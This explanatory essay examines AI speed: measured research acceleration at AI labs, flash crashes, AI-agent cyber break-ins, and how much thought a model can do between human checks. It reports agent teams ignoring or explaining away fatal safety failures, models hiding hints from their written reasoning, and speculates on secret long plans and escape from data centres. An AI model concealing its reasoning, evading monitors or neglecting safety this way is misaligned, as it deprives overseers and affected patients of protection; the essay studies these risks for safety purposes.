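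Research on physical things has less of this freedom. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suggests measuring takeoff by how many years' worth of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in one calendar year after AI has automated all their intellectual work. By that measure, a takeoff that looks explosive inside an AI company could still be slow elsewhere.

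### Progress at twice the old rate

Until late 2026 most of this debate rested on formulas. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far of what is happening inside a leading company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

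The published part of the evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests, including scores from unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models' scores may depend less on practice on the tests than those of other companies' models.

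METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7-fold pace that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks.

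The result surprised some careful forecasters. In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated that serial labour acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55, which by his formula makes overall progress 1.18 times as fast. He expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

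If the pace has doubled, Cotra argues, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Because larger training runs supply part of all progress, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra then rounds up to ten, since months of quick progress have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. (Self-reports deserve suspicion here, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed.)

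Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. If chips grow in proportion to productivity, then under Greenblatt's exponents AI accounts for 55 per cent of their combined effect and the chips for 45 per cent. This lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80 per cent to 44 per cent. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but not growth in compute for experiments.

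The weak point is the assumption that extra chips always cost the same. If they became much more expensive as Anthropic diverted them from training and serving customers, the company would have added fewer, and more of the acceleration would be due to AI. Either way, the disagreement matters less for takeoff than it seems. If AI made the extra experiments worth running, then it started the acceleration, even where the speedup came from using more chips. But a company that relies on adding chips can keep accelerating only as long as it can get more of them.

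### A steeper fall in loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, reports a narrower measure, how well the company's base models predict text they have not seen. A model with a perplexity of 3 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among three equally likely ones. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Pachocki regards the ability to predict text as the source of the intelligence that other training methods harness.

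*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 14 per cent a year after it.

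Prediction improved unusually little in the early part of the record. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4 had been almost three years before, so OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. The factor of seven therefore compares a period of rapid improvement with one of almost none. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen text is small.

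The dates also fit a simpler explanation than AI-driven research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs usually take three to four months, which leaves enough time for the models that followed. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and used chips it already had. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but thinks it should be the default explanation until another fits the evidence better. If it is right, the fall in loss will slow once the backlog is gone, whereas a feedback loop from AI-driven research should keep it steep.

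Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a similar curve for the company and stressed that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The broad capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. In a METR research note of 5 December, three researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If they are right, better prediction doesn't translate directly into better long reasoning.

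### How much of the acceleration is speed?

The fall in loss can't reflect how quickly OpenAI's models write, because the test measures only the accuracy of their predictions. Faster models could have contributed to the fall only by helping the people who designed the training.

Faster text generation is unlikely to have caused Anthropic's acceleration, which began around October 2025. GPT-5.2 wrote 64 tokens a second at the end of that year, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 62 in 2026. Internal models may have been faster, but public models became more capable in those months, while their speed hardly changed until Fable 5.2. Staff remarks suggest that throughput also mattered. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher who says people can "spam 10 ideas" to see what works, and mentions another who runs many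 more experiments at the same time. These remarks are second-hand and come from only two people.

Cotra compares the tenfold gain to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. This describes the size of the gain but not its cause. In the toy model, a tenfold gain could come from agents that work ten times as fast, or from 100 times as many workers at human speed if λ is 0.5, or about 320 times as many if λ is 0.4.

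Speed may still matter a great deal for the level of progress, even if it didn't cause the recent change. Suppose AI gives Anthropic the 5.3-fold labour gain that doubles progress in Greenblatt's formula, and all of this labour comes from agents that think 7.5 times as fast as people, like Fable 5.1. If the same computing capacity instead ran 7.5 times as many agents at human speed, then with λ = 0.5 the labour gain would shrink to 1.9-fold, and progress would run at 1.3 times the old rate instead of twice. With λ = 0.9, it would still run at 1.8 times the old rate. The agents' speed would therefore account for about 70 per cent of the acceleration if λ is 0.5, but less than 20 per cent if λ is 0.9. Nobody has published a measurement of λ for agents doing AI research.

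## Which risks depend on AI being fast, and how do they look now?

Faster research is one reason to worry about the speed of AI. An older worry is that people will lose the chance to step in when something goes wrong. This could happen in three ways, each requiring a different capability. A system might act before anyone can respond, which takes quick reactions but little thought. A single mind might do what amounts to years of thinking between one human check and the next, which takes enormous serial speed. Or many copies might together produce more than people can review, which takes only high throughput.

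### Acting before anyone can respond

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. The programs involved did not think in any ordinary sense.

At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started an automatic program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on another share index, the S&P 500. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs at other firms bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The reselling counted as trading volume, so the fund's program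 could sell faster.

By 2:45:28, orders to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's computers then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving buyers time to return. It had an interest in saying so, but the timing fits. A person could hardly have ordered the halt in time, and it worked because people had written the rule beforehand. But the halt covered only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

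Speed alone didn't cause the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-speed traders followed much the same pattern as on the three days before. The firms that stand between buyers and sellers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb 75,000. Shorter crashes seem to have a similar cause. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) found frequent crashes in US share prices that were over in less than 650 milliseconds. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr compared such events across several years and concluded that liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers, was the main factor. Crashes this fast do, however, leave people no time to step in.

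Today's language models are poorly suited to causing harm this quickly. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay about reaction times, puts the wait for a chatbot's first token at about half a second, so a 650-millisecond crash would be nearly over before the model began its reply. A small model hardwired into a chip, like the one on Taalas's HC1, could write about 11,000 tokens in 650 milliseconds, though, once it started. Simple programs already do harm at this speed, and a small speed advantage can be enough to beat a competitor. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* gives the example of a trader who wins most trades by being a nanosecond faster.

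### Break-ins that fit into one night

The most current evidence about response times comes from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Microsoft reported that AI has cut parts of an attack, including the search for passwords and the theft of data, "from days to minutes" (Coker 2026, *Microsoft*). It also said that none of the methods were new.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an attack on one company's network in which the attacker used several AI agents, each working on a different layer of the defences. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* estimates that human specialists would normally need about two weeks for an operation on this scale. The agents needed less than ten hours, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*. That is about 34 times as fast in calendar time. If the two weeks are two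 working weeks of 40 hours, the agents were 8 times as fast per hour worked, and the rest of the gain comes from not stopping for nights and weekends.

The individual steps are not especially quick. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) describes another Unit 42 investigation, in which an agent ran about 800 distinct commands in 140 active minutes, or one every 10.5 seconds. When a person was in control, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds. An average and a median aren't directly comparable, but the agent's speed advantage per step looks closer to twofold than to a millionfold.

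A defender who was watching could therefore still interrupt such an attack by hand, but it may start and finish while nobody is watching. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* reports that Unit 42 reviewed more than 750 incidents in 2025 and found that the time attackers needed to get data out had dropped from 285 minutes to 72. Those figures probably describe the fastest attacks, not typical ones, and both Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks sell the defences they recommend. Some of the remedies have little to do with speed, because Microsoft's testers mostly exploit the old problem of companies giving too many accounts too much access.

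### Years of thought between checks

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is told from the side of the fast thinkers. Humanity, much cleverer than it is now, lives in a simulation run by slow and rather dim aliens, who send pictures by making stars flicker. People have ten years to study each picture before the next arrives. They work out the aliens' physics and psychology, talk their way onto the aliens' internet, and trick one of them into mixing some vials that came in the post. The mixture builds tiny machines that finally let the humans act quickly. By then, the two sides have been in contact for three days of alien time, which is half a billion years for the humans.

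That is a speed-up factor of about 60 billion, thousands of times larger than even the ratio of processor clock rates to neuron firing rates. The fast thinkers in the story are also a whole civilisation that passes its knowledge on, and they are smarter than their keepers. If the story makes a reader afraid of fast minds, part of that fear comes from their intelligence and numbers.

*slow motion videos as ai risk intuition pumps*, by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, isolates speed better. Critch shows people a slow-motion film of a railway station and asks them to imagine AI systems that act ten million times as fast as humans, so fast that humans would seem like plants or rocks to the AI. Critch tried the comparison on about 30 people, roughly half of them with the film, and thought those who saw it came up with more ideas of their own about what could go wrong.

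One reader calculated that the film is slowed about 26-fold. Claude Fable 5.2, which is on sale, thinks 31 times faster than humans in its fast mode, so the film is closer to that model's speed than to Critch's number. The train took about 4.6 seconds to stop, which would seem like a year and a half at ten million times human speed.

Other readers objected that thinking 100 times as fast doesn't let anyone act 100 times as fast. Moving a drone at 100 times its normal speed takes 10,000 times the energy, and an AI that needs people's help has to wait for them. One reply was that this rewards whoever relies on people least. Another was that the slower party would be like a side in a war that gets only four days a year to think. Both replies seem right for long contests in which planning matters, but weaker where each move depends on the result of a slow physical action.

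The amount of thinking a system can do unsupervised is its speed multiplied by the time until someone next checks on it. For a gap of eight hours, such as overnight, the table converts speed-up factors into human thinking time, using the usual estimate of 8.3 tokens a second. It also gives the price of those tokens at $40 per million, which is what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2's output.

| Speed-up factor | Human thinking time in eight hours | Tokens written | Cost of writing them |
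|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Steinhardt's median for 2030) | 40 hours | 1.2 million | $48 |
| 12 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 96 hours | 3 million | $120 |
| 125 (Steinhardt's figure for owners who pay extra) | 1,000 hours | 30 million | $1,200 |
| 1,000,000 (the forecasters' figure for components) | 913 years | 240 billion | $9.6 million |

At today's speed, a model left unsupervised for an eight-hour night can do a little over two working weeks of human thinking. That is enough to do damage, but employers accept a similar gap in supervision when they send someone on a business trip. To fit a 2,000-hour working year into the same night, a model would have to run at 250 times human speed. A leading model might reach that speed if it were wired into the chip itself, but so far only much less capable models have.

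By the same arithmetic, someone who wanted to check an AI after every 40 hours' worth of thought would have to do so every 3 hours and 20 minutes at 12 times human speed, and every 19 minutes at 125 times. At a million times, the interval is a seventh of a second. A person could then no more interrupt a long deliberation than a quick reaction, so only rules written in advance can help.

### What keeps one mind from thinking for a year

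Money is no longer much of an obstacle at ordinary speeds. The prices in the table exclude the text the model reads. At the hundred-to-one ratio of reading to writing in Artificial Analysis's tests, a night's reading could add $2,400 before any discount for repeated text. A company would hardly notice that sum or the table's price for ordinary speeds. Extra serial speed is the expensive part. No provider sells a leading model at 125 times human speed, so the last two rows show hypothetical token costs.

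Reliability is the harder limit. If a mind has a 1 per cent chance of failing irrecoverably in each hour's worth of thought, it has a 67 per cent chance of getting through 40 hours, a 38 per cent chance of getting through 96, and about one chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000. For an even chance at 1,000 hours, the hourly risk would have to fall to about 0.07 per cent. Faster hardware doesn't help, because the mind reaches its errors sooner as well.

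The calculation assumes that mistakes are never caught, and most of the progress in 2026 seems to have come from catching them. In METR's 2024 tests, the best agents had fallen behind human experts by the eight-hour mark. Two years later, the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem and attacked HAWK worked for days and could test their results as they went. They also worked in teams and kept shared records, so neither case is quite an example of a single model thinking alone. There is much less evidence that a model can think usefully for the equivalent of months about questions with no such test, such as whether a business plan is wise.

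An AI with bad aims would face the same limit, because to carry out a long secret plan it would have to stay on course through hundreds of hours' worth of thought with nothing to check its work. This is somewhat reassuring for now. Customers pay for more reliable models, though, and each improvement in reliability weakens that reassurance.

### More than people can review

One copy of Fable 5.2 can't write 240 billion tokens in a night, but about 81,000 copies running in parallel for eight hours could, at the ordinary speed and price. Their output would be far more than anyone could look over in the morning, although it would not be 913 years of connected thought.

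The problem of speed is now mostly one of throughput, or how much work AI systems can do in total in a given time. The first Fermat run owed far more to the number of agents than to the speed of each, and people took much longer to check Claude's attack on the simplified AES cipher than Claude took to find it. In the comments on Critch's post about speed, a reader asked what a fast AI could do that people can't. The main suggestion was to hold thousands of conversations at once, which existing systems already have the throughput to do.

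An average reader of non-fiction gets through about 5.3 tokens a second, so keeping up with one copy of Fable 5.2 would take roughly 19 people reading without a break. One person would need nearly 160 working years to read the six billion tokens of the Fermat run. The reading load is the number of copies times the speed of each, so running the copies at half speed would help only as much as running half as many.

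Nobody needs to read everything. Managers don't read every message their staff write, and nobody had to read the Fermat proofs, because Lean checked them. Overload is a danger where mistakes matter and there is no easy way to test for them. The obvious solution in those cases is to have agents check one another.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works. They gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Catching 95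 per cent of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to at least $1,445. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

Teams chose safety less often than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer can't tell from tests of a single agent how a team of the same agents will behave, and can infer little from a team's good result on one job about how it will do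 on the next.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, an effect psychologists know from bystanders who each leave it to someone else to call for help. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's business. In the sepsis job, these behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between single agents and teams. In the news job the link was much weaker, and it consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The behaviour has some justification, because people want an agent to stay within its assignment, and one that rewrites its colleagues' work on its own initiative can also do harm.

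Reviews did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, programmers reviewing each other, and reviews by the manager, each with ordinary instructions and with instructions that stressed the safety of the whole system. The best approach made one agent responsible for the safety of the finished product, with the power to change any part of it, and had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. In the sepsis job, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

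The experiment covers only Claude models and mostly small teams, and the two programming jobs forced a conflict that ordinary work may not contain. It also doesn't measure the effect of speed, since the same agents writing at a tenth of the pace would presumably have left the same gaps. The danger comes from dividing the work, which companies do to get it done sooner. More reviewers, human or artificial, may add little if each of them looks at only one piece.

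### What readable reasoning is worth

Models do much of their long thinking in written text, and slowly enough for another program to monitor it in real time. Early forecasters did not expect overseers to have this advantage. A person would need more than two and a half hours to read a chain of 50,000 tokens, so people can read only samples, but they can go back to the record when something looks wrong.

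Such records have already proved useful. Srinivasan and colleagues detected diffusion of responsibility by having another Claude model read every agent's transcript and support each finding with an exact quotation. In the attacks that Unit 42 traced, notes the agents left on their reasoning inside their scripts helped investigators recognise that an AI was at work. The agents in both cases had little reason to hide what they were doing, so these cases are weaker evidence that records would be useful against a model that did.

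The main doubt is whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent of the time. Training rewards a model mainly for right answers, and an honest account of how it reached them may bring no extra reward.

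Still, using a hint is easy enough for a model to do in a single forward pass. When a calculation is too long for one pass, the model has to write down some intermediate results. Written reasoning should therefore be most informative about long and difficult thought, which is the kind that matters if an AI can do years' worth of deliberation between checks. It is a weaker guide to short decisions, because a large model can do a lot of computation in 80 layers. The text may also include every step of a plan but leave out the motive.

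Reasoning in readable text is also slow, which gives developers a reason to replace it. A model that reasoned in a few passes, as Gwern proposes, might answer hundreds of times sooner and leave almost nothing to read. The leading models currently reason in text because that works best, so safety and capability both favor it. If another method overtakes it, developers will have to decide how much speed to give up to keep a readable record.

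### Does the data centre make fast AI easier to govern?

A fast AI has to run at a single site. When chips split each layer of a model, a typical 80-layer model needs 320 exchanges of data per token. Between sites 5,000 kilometres apart, each exchange would take about 25 milliseconds over optical fibre, so every token would take 8 seconds, more than 60 times as long as a person needs. Engineers could instead give each site its own layers, which would cut the crossings to two per token, but the model would still write fewer than 20 tokens a second.

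Very fast AI systems are easier to govern because of what they need to run: expensive chips packed closely together, a great deal of electricity, and an owner who can be identified and located. Few companies can supply all this, inspectors can find the buildings, and the power can be cut off. For the same reason, a leading model that escaped onto scattered home computers would be unlikely to keep running at its former speed.

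Separate copies face no such limit, because they hardly need to exchange data while generating text. GLM-5, a large model that anyone can download, runs on a single server with eight chips, so a thousand copies could run in a thousand different places. Small models run on a gaming card, and the trading programs of 2010 needed less than that. Controlling large data centres therefore protects most against a single very fast mind, less against many ordinary ones, and hardly at all against simple programs that react quickly.

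Someone who can locate a data centre still can't tell from the outside what its chips are doing. One forward pass may serve hundreds of customers, and a harmful request draws the same power as a harmless one. The attacker in Unit 42's case told investigators that the agents ran on frontier models. If so, the tokens very probably came from a well-known company's data centre, and the break-in succeeded anyway. The companies that own the largest data centres are also the first to use the strongest models, so outsiders benefit from this concentration only if a government or someone else has the power to inspect what the data centres are running.
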